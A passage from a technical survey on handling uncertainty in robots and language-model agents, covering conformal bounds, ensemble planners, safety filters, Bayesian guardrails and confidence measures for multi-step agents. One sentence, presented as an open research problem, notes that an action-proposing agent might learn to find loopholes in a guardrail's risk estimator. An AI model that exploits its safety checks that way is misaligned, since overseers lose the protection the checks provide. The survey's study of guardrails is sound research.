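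Designers can build this controller without an error bound, but they still need one to know which guarantee applies. A large safety term also has drawbacks. In a simulated corridor, it kept a robot near the centre, far from its intended path, when the actual error was small. If the term is too large, the controller also reacts sharply to tiny changes in the estimate, which makes it less robust, and it may require actions that limited motors can't produce.

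### How much a conformance test can establish

All these guarantees depend on error bounds that engineers check by sampling. Even if all 40,000 readings in the landing study had conformed, engineers could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that at most 0.017% of readings break the contract. At that rate, the chance of at least one bad reading among the 1,000 in a landing could be as high as 17%.

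Testing whole runs is more informative. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) divide the possible states into regions and record the largest error in each region during each run. They divide the permitted failure rate among the regions and use conformal prediction to set an error bound for each one. If the total permitted rate is 5%, there is at least a 95% probability that every reading in a new run is within its region's bound. If the worst-case calculation shows that the system is safe under these bounds, the whole run is safe with at least that probability.

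They tested this on a simulated car that has to climb a hill and estimates its position from images. With seven regions, 95.2% of new runs stayed within the bounds throughout. Summed over all 90 steps, the calculated range of positions was 21% narrower than with the best version of Cleaveland and colleagues' method, which varies the bounds by time. The calculation took 256 hours, compared with 48 for that version. With only two regions, the range was wider than with any version of the older method, so the benefit depends on dividing the states finely enough.

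The team blurred the images to imitate poor conditions absent from the perception network's training data. But the runs used to set the bounds had the same blur, so the experiment does not show what would happen under a different kind of blur. The guarantee also holds only for the controller used in those runs.

Sun and colleagues measured the effect of an untested change. The errors in their quadcopter's estimates came mainly from a delay between the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter's position. The researchers trained the contract with a camera buffer of one image, then increased the buffer, which made the images arrive later.

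| Camera buffer size | True position outside the contract's set |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (as in training) | 0.19% |
| 2 | 0.93% |
| 3 | 2.05% |
| 4 | 4.07% |
| 5 | 11.05% |

Changing one software setting, the buffer size, made the contract fail 58 times as often with the same camera and pad. An engineer listing conditions that might affect the camera would probably think of fog and low sun before buffer size. Miao and colleagues rely on experts to name the important conditions, and a contract cannot account for any the experts omit. Li and colleagues also limit their claims to cases where conditions in use have the same distribution as those in the samples.

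For some conditions, calculation could replace sampling. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) starts from a three-dimensional model of a scene, made of many small coloured blobs, and a continuous range of camera positions. It computes lower and upper bounds on each pixel's colour that hold for every position in the range, including those that sampling would miss. It can handle scenes with more than 750,000 blobs. The bounds apply to images of the model, so their accuracy for real images depends on how well the model matches the real scene. For example, bounds computed from a model built from clear-day photographs do not cover what the camera will see in fog.

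## Planning with a learned model of how the world responds

A perception contract bounds an agent's error about the present state. A planner must also predict what its actions will do, and a learned model predicts badly where it has little data. Searching makes this worse because the planner compares many plans and picks the one with the highest predicted value, which may be high only because the model overestimates it.

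### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose a planner compares plans that are all worth zero, and its estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is usually too high even though each estimate is unbiased.

| Plans compared | Average apparent value of the best-looking plan |
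| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name. The chosen plan falls short of its estimate by less when the plans' true values are further apart, because the plan with the highest estimate is then more likely to be the best one. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this in a correction, after finding an error in the simulation behind some of their original figures. The same effect occurred in the planner that Ono and colleagues tested against 100 sampled disturbances.

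Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate towards the value of a typical plan. If true values have mean m and variance τ², and an estimate has error variance σ², the adjusted value is

m + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (estimate − m).

The adjustment can change which plan ranks highest. Suppose the plans' true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A familiar plan has an estimated value of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.5, and an unfamiliar plan has an estimated value of 2.0 with a standard error of 2.0. After adjustment, the estimates are 0.8 for the familiar plan and 0.4 for the unfamiliar one.

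A planner that uses a learned model rarely has σ for each plan. The model's errors are largest for actions missing from the training data, and an unrestricted search will try many of those. The model also uses each predicted state to make its next prediction, so later predictions can build on an early error. The search then finds plans that succeed only in the model, a problem researchers call model exploitation.

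### Ensembles, and averaging over them

Designers can find where a model is unreliable by training several models, called an ensemble, on the same task from different random starting points. The models' predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ where data are scarce, so the size of the difference is a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, built a planner on this idea called PETS, for probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling. Each network in the ensemble outputs a probability distribution over the next state. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) sets out how PETS uses them. To score a sequence of actions, the planner starts N simulated copies of the present state, known as particles,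 and samples each one's next state from a network's prediction, step by step, up to a horizon H. The score is the average total reward,

(1/N) × sum over particles i and steps t of r(sₜⁱ, aₜ).

An evolutionary search keeps the best-scoring action sequences and tries variations on them. The robot carries out the start of the best one, then plans again. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies PETS to cutting emissions, each particle uses one randomly chosen network for the whole plan, so errors specific to one network appear as differences between particles.

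PETS mattered at the time because it needed little data. Chua and colleagues found that, on a simulated running robot, it matched the final performance of two leading methods that learn without a world model, using 8 times fewer samples than one and 125 times fewer than the other.

Averaging also weakens the optimiser's curse. If five networks make independent errors of one unit each, the error of their average is 0.45 units, and the best-looking of 100 worthless plans appears worth 1.1 instead of 2.5. But the average ignores the disagreement itself. Suppose our robot can pass close to an obstacle or take a detour, and five networks predict these values:

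| Plan | Networks 1 to 4 | Network 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close pass | 10 | −20 | 4 | 12 |
| Detour | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

PETS chooses the close pass. This is reasonable if each network is equally likely to be right and the values reflect how bad a collision really is, but it is a poor choice if network 5 is the only one that happened to learn what goes wrong near obstacles.

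### Subtracting a penalty

The next generation of methods came from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent must learn a policy from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything out. Nothing then corrects a policy that exploits its model. *MOPO* (2020), short for model-based offline policy optimisation, trains the policy inside the learned model but replaces the reward r with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a),

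where u is the model's uncertainty about the result of action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If we apply the same idea to the robot's two plans, with the standard deviation as u, the detour wins whenever λ is above 1/12.

The theorem behind MOPO compares the learned policy with every alternative policy π:

return of the learned policy ≥ return of π − 2λ × uncertainty that π accumulates.

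With λ = 1, the guarantee subtracts twice a policy's accumulated uncertainty from its return. If some policy would earn 100 and accumulate 5 units of uncertainty, the learned policy earns at least 90. A policy that would earn 150 but accumulate 60 units guarantees only that the learned policy earns at least 30. The learned policy is therefore guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best policy that stays where the model is accurate.

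The theorem requires u to be a true upper bound on the model's error, and nobody has such a bound for a neural network. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that MOPO instead uses a rule of thumb, the largest noise level that any network in the ensemble predicts. This measures aleatoric uncertainty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as typically based on disagreement between the networks. Disagreement suits the purpose better, because the networks could all predict little noise and still predict different outcomes. A later version, in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), penalises epistemic uncertainty and has been used to train policies for real robots.

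A designer can also keep the agent near familiar actions. MOReL discourages the policy from leaving the region where its model is reliable, and conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the recorded data. Like MOPO's penalty, these methods trade uncertainty against reward, so the agent can still take an unfamiliar action if the predicted reward is large enough.

### Treating uncertainty as a failure to avoid

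*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces the penalty with a constraint. Its method, UNISafe, overrides a robot's ordinary policy when an action could lead to a failure or to a situation that the world model cannot predict.

The world model compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, the latent state z, and predicts the next latent state from the present one and an action. A classifier ℓ(z) is negative if the state looks like a failure, such as a toppled tower. From these the designers compute a safety value,

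V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′) },

where z′ is the predicted next state. V measures how close the robot will come to failure if it does its best from now on, and a negative value means that it can no longer avoid one. The filter lets the policy's action through if V at the predicted next state is above a small margin, and otherwise substitutes the safest action it can find.

The weak point is the maximum over actions because, like any search, it finds the model's errors. Seo and colleagues show this with a simulated car that must stay out of a rectangular area. The training data contain no car entering that area. If the car drives in, the model predicts that it will jump to a safe place elsewhere. A generative model tends to turn an unfamiliar input into a familiar-looking output, and the training data contain plenty of safe driving. The safety calculation treats the predicted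 jump as real and rates driving into the area as safe.

Inspecting the predicted state for signs of trouble doesn't help, because the state after the jump looks normal. UNISafe examines the transition. Alongside the world model, the team trained an ensemble of five to ten small networks to predict the next latent state from the present state and action, each with its own noise level. The uncertainty is

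u = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions,

the same split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty as in the example of the pedestrian at the kerb. They use a version of entropy (Rényi entropy of order 2) that has an exact formula for mixtures of bell curves, so the robot can compute it in real time.

Suppose two networks predict positions 10 cm apart. If each predicts noise of 5 cm, u is 0.38, more than half the maximum of 0.69 for two networks that predict equal noise. If each predicts noise of 20 cm, u is only 0.03, because their predicted ranges of outcomes largely overlap.

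The team sets the threshold ε with a conformal rule. For each held-out trajectory, they find the level that 95% of the uncertainty values stay below, then choose ε high enough to cover that level in 95% of trajectories (both figures are 90% in the experiment on a real robot). This limits false alarms on familiar data, but it doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar transitions the threshold will catch, because the team had no labelled examples of those.

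Finally, the method replaces ℓ(z) in the safety calculation with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive scaling constant. Uncertainty above the threshold now counts as a failure. Because V looks ahead, the filter also avoids states from which the robot could not help drifting into unpredictable territory. If even the safest available action is too uncertain, an extended version stops the robot and asks for a person.

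### What the filter achieved

The team first tested the car with 1,000 safe trajectories and no examples of failure. With the calibrated threshold, the filter recognised 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it recognised to 43%, so the calibration matters a good deal. A detector that used only the predicted state recognised 56% of unsafe states, as one would expect from the jumping car. MOPO's noise measure recognised 88%, but it also rejected more than a fifth of the safe states.

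In a second test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the training data included 50 random drives, some of which hit it. An otherwise identical filter that ignored uncertainty misclassified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting positions, UNISafe kept the car safe 82% of the time and the other filter 63%. With 500 random drives in the training data, the two filters were equally accurate, because the data contained enough failures for the model to predict them.

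In the next, harder task, a simulated robot arm working from camera images had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each row of the table covers 1,000 starting positions.

| What the filter avoids | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
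| Known failures and high disagreement (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and high predicted noise | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| Known failures and high variance between predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The last filter had slightly fewer failures than UNISafe, but only by preventing the robot from finishing over a quarter of the time. Its uncertainty measure ignores how much noise each network predicts, so it counts ordinary randomness as lack of knowledge. A filter trained with an adapted version of conservative Q-learning, which used no measure of uncertainty, failed 33% of the time.

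On a real robot arm playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had brought the tower down. With the filter that accounted only for recorded failures, the tower fell in 82% of replays. With UNISafe, which overrode 19% of the actions, it fell in 8%. The replays don't test whether the robot could still win the game with so many corrections.

The team also compared the constraint with a penalty. They trained a MOPO-style policy for the block task, with the same disagreement measure as u. It failed 63% of the time, and 95% when they varied the blocks' size, weight and friction. Adding the UNISafe filter to that policy cut these failure rates to 26% and 36%. The penalty did little to keep the policy safe, but it did help the policy learn the task, since without the penalty the policy did nothing useful.

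### Choosing actions by their predicted outcomes

Several 2026 studies examine a simpler use of a world model, in which the agent proposes some actions, uses the model to predict the outcome of each, and carries out the one with the best predicted outcome. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested this with a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. When they used a world model to choose among eight of the network's proposals, success over 16 simulated tasks rose from 65% to 77%.

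The same study also shows a failure that better prediction cannot fix. The planner predicted five steps ahead and chose the actions whose predicted states came closest to a target image. When the team replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly, the planner succeeded 92% of the time with a target five steps away and 41% with a target twenty steps away. With the learned model, it succeeded 40% of the time at twenty steps, so nearly all of the failures at that distance came from how the planner scored its options. A gripper may have to move away from an object to get into position, and a score based on closeness penalizes that move.

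The tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Making the predictor 81 times larger did not extend the useful range, but predicting all the way to the target did, and so did using nearer targets. For distant goals, planning once without observing again succeeded in 23% of runs, replanning after new observations in 30%, predicting as far as the goal in 47%, and following nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration in 76%. An uncertainty penalty would not have helped the planner that predicted only a short way ahead, because its predictions were accurate.

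*Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found much less to gain from selection. Their model produces each action together with a picture of its expected result. At each of 48 decision points in simulated kitchen tasks, they tried 16 candidate actions from the same state and let the same policy finish the task. Choosing at random succeeded 68.9% of the time, and choosing a successful candidate whenever there was one would have raised that to 79.2%. At 42 of the 48 points, the candidates all succeeded or all failed, so no selection rule could have made a difference. The 79.2% may be a little too high, because each candidate was tried only once and some of the successes may have been luck.

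Practical scores recovered little of that gap. In full runs with four candidates per decision, selecting by the model's own estimate of future reward worked best, with a success rate of 66.8% compared with 65.9% without selection. A different mix of tasks could easily produce a difference that size. Two scores from a vision-language model were tied across all four candidates in 60% and 79% of decisions, respectively.

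Selection therefore helps when the candidates lead to different results and the score can be used to identify the better ones. In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to meet both conditions by searching only when a learned monitor estimates that the policy is no longer making progress. A planner then looks for a short correction and hands control back to the policy. The success rate rose from 72.6% to 81.5% on ten simulated tasks and from 40% to 60% on a real arm.

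Crosby and colleagues' planner has to vary the actions enough to find a correction, but implausible actions lead to prediction errors that the search will exploit. It therefore starts from the policy's proposal and varies it only along combinations of movements common in the recorded data. For one policy, this reduced the search from 60 dimensions to 13. They report that this restriction reduces exploitation of the errors but doesn't eliminate it.

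### Caution over competing hypotheses

An ensemble roughly approximates a set of hypotheses about how the world works. Theorists have asked what an agent could guarantee if it instead had a Bayesian probability for every hypothesis. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that collects world models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the policy with the best worst case across those models, which is the max-min rule applied to world models.

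The level β works like the coverage of a prediction set. The software agent deletes the folder at β = 0.95 and leaves it alone at β = 0.99.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an event of a kind that has not happened before. The designers do not have to list the events they fear, as long as the agent's set of world models can describe events of that kind. The proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. The agent is impossible to run in practice because it needs exact probabilities over an enormous set of possible worlds.

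Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use the same idea for a guardrail, a check that blocks an action if the chance of harm could exceed a limit. The true chance of harm depends on the true hypothesis τ*, which nobody knows. They bound it by the most alarming hypothesis that is still credible:

P(harm | action, τ*, data) ≤ max over credible τ of P(harm | action, τ, data).

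A hypothesis is credible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the more probable ones. The bound holds at every moment and for every action, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

α < δ × the prior probability of τ*.

The proof relies on the fact that evidence rarely makes the true hypothesis much less probable. If the true hypothesis generates the data, the reciprocal of its probability does not rise on average, however the data depend on one another. A standard inequality then shows that the probability of the true hypothesis has at most a chance δ of ever falling below δ times its starting value. If it never falls that low, the true hypothesis stays in the credible set, so the maximum over the set is at least as large as the value under the true hypothesis.

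A simpler version applies to independent, identically distributed data. With enough data, the agent can use the single hypothesis with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and an agent whose actions change what it sees next does not get independent data.

Both versions assume a countable list of hypotheses in which the truth has a probability above zero. Choosing α in the first version also requires a value for that probability, or at least a lower limit.

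Suppose the software agent assigns a 97% probability to a good backup existing, 2% to the log referring to another folder, and 1% to the backup being unreadable. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05%, so all three hypotheses are credible and the guardrail blocks deletion. The agent then opens the backup, using a check that wrongly passes a missing or unreadable backup once in 1,000 times. If the check passes, the probabilities of the two bad hypotheses fall to about 0.002% and 0.001%. Both hypotheses drop out of the credible set, and the guardrail allows the deletion.

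However, the stakes are high enough to require more than 95% confidence. At 99.9%, α must be below 0.001%. Both bad hypotheses remain credible after the check, and harm is certain under each, so the guardrail still blocks the action, even though the probability of losing the folder is now about 0.003%, an expected loss of 0.03 against a gain of 10. The agent would need a second, independent check to satisfy the guardrail.

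Bengio and colleagues found this overcaution in an experiment. An agent chose among ten options with unknown average rewards and had 1,024 hypotheses about them. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the run. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every option, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near one, it usually underestimated the risk of the dangerous options. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a plain guardrail that averages the risk over all hypotheses. With 1,024 hypotheses, α must be below about 0.00005 for the theorem to hold with 95% confidence, and the guardrail is overcautious at values that low.

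They list this among the open problems, along with the difficulty of computing the probabilities. Another is that the agent proposing the actions might learn to find loopholes in the guardrail's learned risk estimator, which would again be model exploitation.

### Errors that every model shares

Networks trained on the same records can all make the same mistake, and their disagreement won't reveal it. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even where their ensemble agrees. Suppose five models each have an error variance of 1 for the value of a plan, and half of that variance comes from error common to all of them. Averaging their estimates leaves a variance of 0.6, and the best-looking of 100 plans whose true value is zero still appears worth 1.9. Adding more models can't bring that apparent value below about 1.8. A planner that avoids disagreement can therefore still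 choose a plan because of the shared error.

Bayesian methods have the same weakness if the true hypothesis is not among those the agent considers. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and an agent that considers only two biased ones. If these land heads 60% and 40% of the time, a typical imbalance after 1,000 flips, such as 32 more heads than tails or the reverse, gives odds of about 430,000 to one for one wrong hypothesis over the other. With more flips, the agent will swing forever between near-certainty in each, so there is almost never meaningful disagreement among its hypotheses.

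Comparing predictions with what happens can expose a shared error. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?*, study robots that carry out commands wrongly, for instance because a joint has slipped. The world model assumes that every command is carried out as given, so its predictions don't show the fault. Their method estimates which distortion of the commands would best explain the recent observations, then corrects for it. Success on a simulated pushing task rose from 65.0% to 86.2%, though on a harder task it rose only from 37.8% to 43.2%. On a real arm, the method found an offset in the base joint that no joint sensor registered and cut the reaching error from 36 mm to 3–5 mm.

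The overall size of the prediction error was a poor indicator of a fault. A faulty motor that moves the arm less than commanded can make the error smaller, since small movements are easier to predict. The method instead tests for errors in the particular directions that a faulty command would produce. This requires evidence from several actions. A robot pushing a block has time to collect that evidence, but the software agent would see the result of a deletion too late to prevent it.

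### What a pessimistic agent does not learn

A pessimistic agent avoids actions whose outcomes it is uncertain about, so it never collects the data that would show whether those actions are bad. If the robot always takes the detour, the five networks' predictions about the close pass will continue to differ. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports a related problem, that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the expert's behaviour is in its data. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

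Cohen and Hutter give the agent a mentor, which is a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. If this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random amount, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. The agent can then learn from the outcome without having risked acting on its own judgement. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks the mentor for help less and less often. The guarantee does not cover mistakes the mentor makes.

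Where mistakes do little harm, an agent can instead seek out uncertainty. The PETS-based controller in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* first deliberately visits the states where its ensemble's predictions are most uncertain, and only then plans for reward. In effect, it reverses the sign of MOPO's penalty during the first phase. Seo and colleagues suggest similar exploration to improve their world model, but a robot that explores this way near a Jenga tower will sometimes knock it over.

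Opening a backup is a safer option for the software agent, because it gives the agent information and destroys nothing. But pessimism alone does not lead the agent to open one, because the max-min rule never favours checking.

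## How language-model agents record uncertainty and carry it between steps

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed requires a probability for every hypothesis about the world. A language-model agent rarely keeps a list of these probabilities. Its beliefs about a server or a customer are stored in its context, memory and internal activations, none of which has to include a probability.

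### Where the belief resides

The context is the text that the model reads before each action: the user's request, its earlier reasoning and the results of its tool calls. Memory is text that the surrounding software saves elsewhere and retrieves later, sometimes in another session. The activations are the numbers that the network computes as it reads, and they can hold information missing from the model's answers. In research that Lin and colleagues survey, small classifiers that took these numbers as input could distinguish questions with no answer from questions that a larger model could answer.

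Uncertainty is easy to lose when text moves between these places. Suppose the software agent reads the backup log and notes that the backup "appears complete". When the context later grows too long, a model shortens the note to "backup complete". Without the word "appears", the agent treats a guess as something it has checked in its next step. Uncertainty can also be lost when one agent passes its result to another, which *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a handoff.

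Such mistakes last when an agent stores them in memory. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose calls to a service repeatedly time out. The agent stores the conclusion "API X failed", although the service may only have been limiting the rate of requests. It then avoids the service, so it never makes the call that would correct the record. The robot that always took the detour had the same problem.

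### Three measures of confidence

A language model picks each token (a word or part of one) from a probability distribution, and the simplest measure of confidence uses the probabilities of the tokens it picked. This takes no extra computation, but the probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models. The measure also mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about content. For example, probability is split between "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", even though they are the same answer.

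Another approach is to have the model answer several times and measure how much the answers agree. A version called semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Lin and colleagues point out that actions are harder to group, because whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences. For example, two delete commands may differ by one character and destroy different folders. Repeating an agent's whole run many times also takes a lot of compute.

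The agent can instead state its confidence, as a percentage or in words. This takes little computation and works with any model, but no theory connects the stated figure to the true probability. According to Lin and colleagues, training on human feedback can make these statements less reliable and more overconfident.

Researchers developed all three measures mainly for single answers. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether averaging each measure over a whole run could predict failure on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks with a simulated user. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a measure ranks a random failed run as more uncertain than a random successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

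| Agent and task | Success rate | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.597 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.624 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.469 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.580 |

Only GPT-4.1's telecom runs showed a statistically significant correlation between these measures and success. Oh and colleagues did not test agreement between samples because of its cost. Their results cover two older models and simple averages, so other ways of combining the steps may work better. But a measure that works for single answers should be tested on whole runs before anyone relies on it for them.

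Part of the difficulty is that an agent often has several good options. If it could equally well list the files first or read the log first, its next action is hard to predict, but nothing is wrong. Oh et al. observe that the measures cannot distinguish this harmless variety from ignorance about what to do.

### Calibrated steps do not make a calibrated run

Lin and colleagues show that multiplying an agent's confidences at each step can underestimate or overestimate the chance that the whole run succeeds, even when every confidence is calibrated. In their example, one toss of a fair coin decides both steps of a two-step task, and the agent states a calibrated confidence of one half at each step. The product is one quarter, but the run succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never succeeds if the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails.

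For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the true chance of success is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. The coin examples have correlations of 1 and −1.

For longer tasks, as for the robot's ten steps, the overall chance of failure depends on how much the failures overlap. If each of ten steps succeeds 97% of the time, the whole run succeeds between 70% of the time (if failures never overlap) and 97% of the time (if they always do). A misread backup log makes failures overlap, because every later step that relies on it fails too.

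The correct product uses each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. In the coin examples, this gives ½ × 1 = ½ and ½ × 0 = 0. These conditional chances are hard to estimate late in a run because few runs get that far without a failure. If 5% of the remaining runs fail at each step, only about 77 of 1,000 have had no failures after 50 steps.

Any method that multiplies confidence across steps also assumes that one failed step ruins the run, but real agents retry commands and change plans. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend forecasting the final outcome directly at several checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they compare the agent's forecasts with the share of runs reaching that checkpoint that eventually succeeded.

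In three experiments with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. The step number can be informative because a run that is still going after many steps may well be failing, so a useful confidence report should add information beyond it.

Pooling all the checkpoints also hid overconfidence late in the runs, much as the detector's daytime results hid its overconfidence at night. Those late steps may be when a software agent deletes something.

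Lin and colleagues also measured how strongly errors at different steps are correlated. With chains of questions, they found a small positive correlation in only one of four conditions, and the evidence for it was weak. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, success at a step was positively correlated with having made no earlier errors in both models tested. Beyond the first few steps, the product of the steps' success rates was lower than the actual reliability. So if the product of an agent's stated confidences is far above its real success rate, positive correlation cannot be the reason, and the designer should look for overconfidence at the separate steps.

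### Present and inherited uncertainty

A step can look certain only because the agent has already committed itself to a guess. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate the uncertainty of a decision dₜ into a present and an inherited part:

H(dₜ) = H(dₜ | earlier decisions) + I(dₜ ; earlier decisions).

H is entropy, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the earlier decisions reduces the uncertainty about this one. Suppose the software agent guesses which of two folders the user meant, with equal probability, and then deletes the folder it guessed. Once the agent has guessed, the deletion is certain, so measuring uncertainty at that step alone gives 0 bits. Yet over many runs the agent would delete each folder half the time, so the deletion has 1 bit of uncertainty, all of it inherited from the guess.

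UProp estimates uncertainty by sampling, because an exact calculation would require exploring every combination of decisions. At each step it samples ten possible decisions and follows one of them, and it repeats the whole process to get ten runs. A step passes on more uncertainty to later steps if the alternatives differ a lot from the decision the agent followed.

On a set of Linux tasks, UProp averaged an AUROC of 0.771 over five models, compared with 0.748 for the best single-answer measure averaged over the steps. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. The gains are modest, and the models are now old. The inherited part does carry information, since removing it lowered the AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4 to 7 points.

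Duan and colleagues also found that inherited uncertainty makes up most of the total after the first few steps. This partly follows from the definition, because the estimate adds a term for every earlier decision and so tends to grow as the run gets longer. They correct for length when they compare runs, but the growing share at later steps is still weak evidence that agents really become less certain.

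The method has two further limits for an agent with powerful tools. It assumes that the same decisions always produce the same observations, so it measures how much the agent's choices vary, not whether a tool result is true. An agent that reads a false log entry and accepts it in every run would appear perfectly certain. Sampling ten runs also means carrying out the commands ten times, which requires a disposable copy of the server if a command deletes something.

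### Does interaction add uncertainty or remove it?

Oh and colleagues object that methods like UProp focus on how uncertainty spreads and neglect how an agent reduces it. An agent that books flights may start without knowing the user's dates or budget, but it can ask for them. A good measure of uncertainty should therefore fall after the agent gathers information, and the right update depends on the kind of action taken.

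The two sides partly describe different quantities. Oh and colleagues' own formula for the uncertainty of a whole run adds up the entropies of its actions and observations, and this sum can never fall when outcomes are discrete. Suppose the software agent asks which of the two folders the user meant. The reply was unpredictable, so it adds 1 bit to the uncertainty of the run as a sequence of events, but it also removes the agent's 1 bit of uncertainty about the right folder. The decision about deletion depends on the agent's uncertainty about the folder, which UProp's sum does not measure.

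Falling uncertainty is not a reliable sign of success either. Oh and colleagues plotted the average uncertainty of actions over the course of the runs and found that it did not separate successes from failures. In the telecom tasks, uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of the failed runs than of the successful ones. An agent can settle on a wrong account of the problem and then act on it confidently, so interaction can reduce its uncertainty while its early errors persist. This fits the correlations that Lin and colleagues found in ALFWorld.

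Better data would help settle how much each effect contributes. Oh and colleagues examined 44 agent benchmarks and found that only 4 assess every turn. With most of the others, researchers can see that a run failed but not where it went wrong.

### Passing on the alternatives

A single confidence score is hard for the next agent to update when new evidence arrives. Suppose a first agent reads the log and assigns 97% to a good backup, 2% to the log referring to another folder and 1% to an unreadable backup. A second agent then finds that the folder's name does not match the name in the log. If such a mismatch is 18 times as likely when the log refers to another folder as under either of the other two explanations, the probabilities become 72%, 27% and 1%. If the second agent had received only the 97% figure, it would not know what the other 3% stood for and would have to work out the alternatives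 again.

Sending a full written account of the alternatives solves this, but the account grows with every handoff. Shi and colleagues' method, LProp, passes on a compact numerical package instead. For each candidate answer, it holds a weight and a short list of numbers derived from the model's activations. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network calculates an adjustment for each candidate. In the simplest version of the method, the new weight is proportional to

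old weight × exp(adjustment).

If the adjustment were the logarithm of the evidence's probability under that candidate, this would be Bayes' rule. LProp learns the adjustment from examples.

The team tested two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. One stage received private evidence and passed its result to a second stage, which then received further evidence. LProp gave the best answers and the highest AUROC in all eight combinations of model and question set. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the larger model's answer score was 0.831 with LProp, against 0.787 for the next best method, and its AUROC was 0.80, against 0.70. LProp used 71% fewer tokens than UProp on average. UProp's AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.65 in these tests, so its advantage over simpler measures may not extend far beyond the settings in which Duan and colleagues tested it.

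In a further experiment with the larger model, LProp corrected more initial mistakes when it passed on the full package than when it passed on only the probabilities or a 128-token written summary. The activations therefore contributed something that neither the probabilities nor the short summary contained.

However, the designer needs access to the model's activations, which commercial services seldom provide, and has to train the components for each setting. A package made for one model is generally useless to another. People also can't read it, so a supervisor who wants to know why the agent doubts the backup still needs an explanation in words.

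Liao and colleagues keep the alternatives in readable form. Their system, BeliefMem, stores several conclusions about the same fact, each with its own number. The failed API calls would produce one entry for a permanent failure and another for a temporary limit, and the agent sees both when it consults its memory. Evidence of strength Δ for a conclusion raises its number from p to

1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ),

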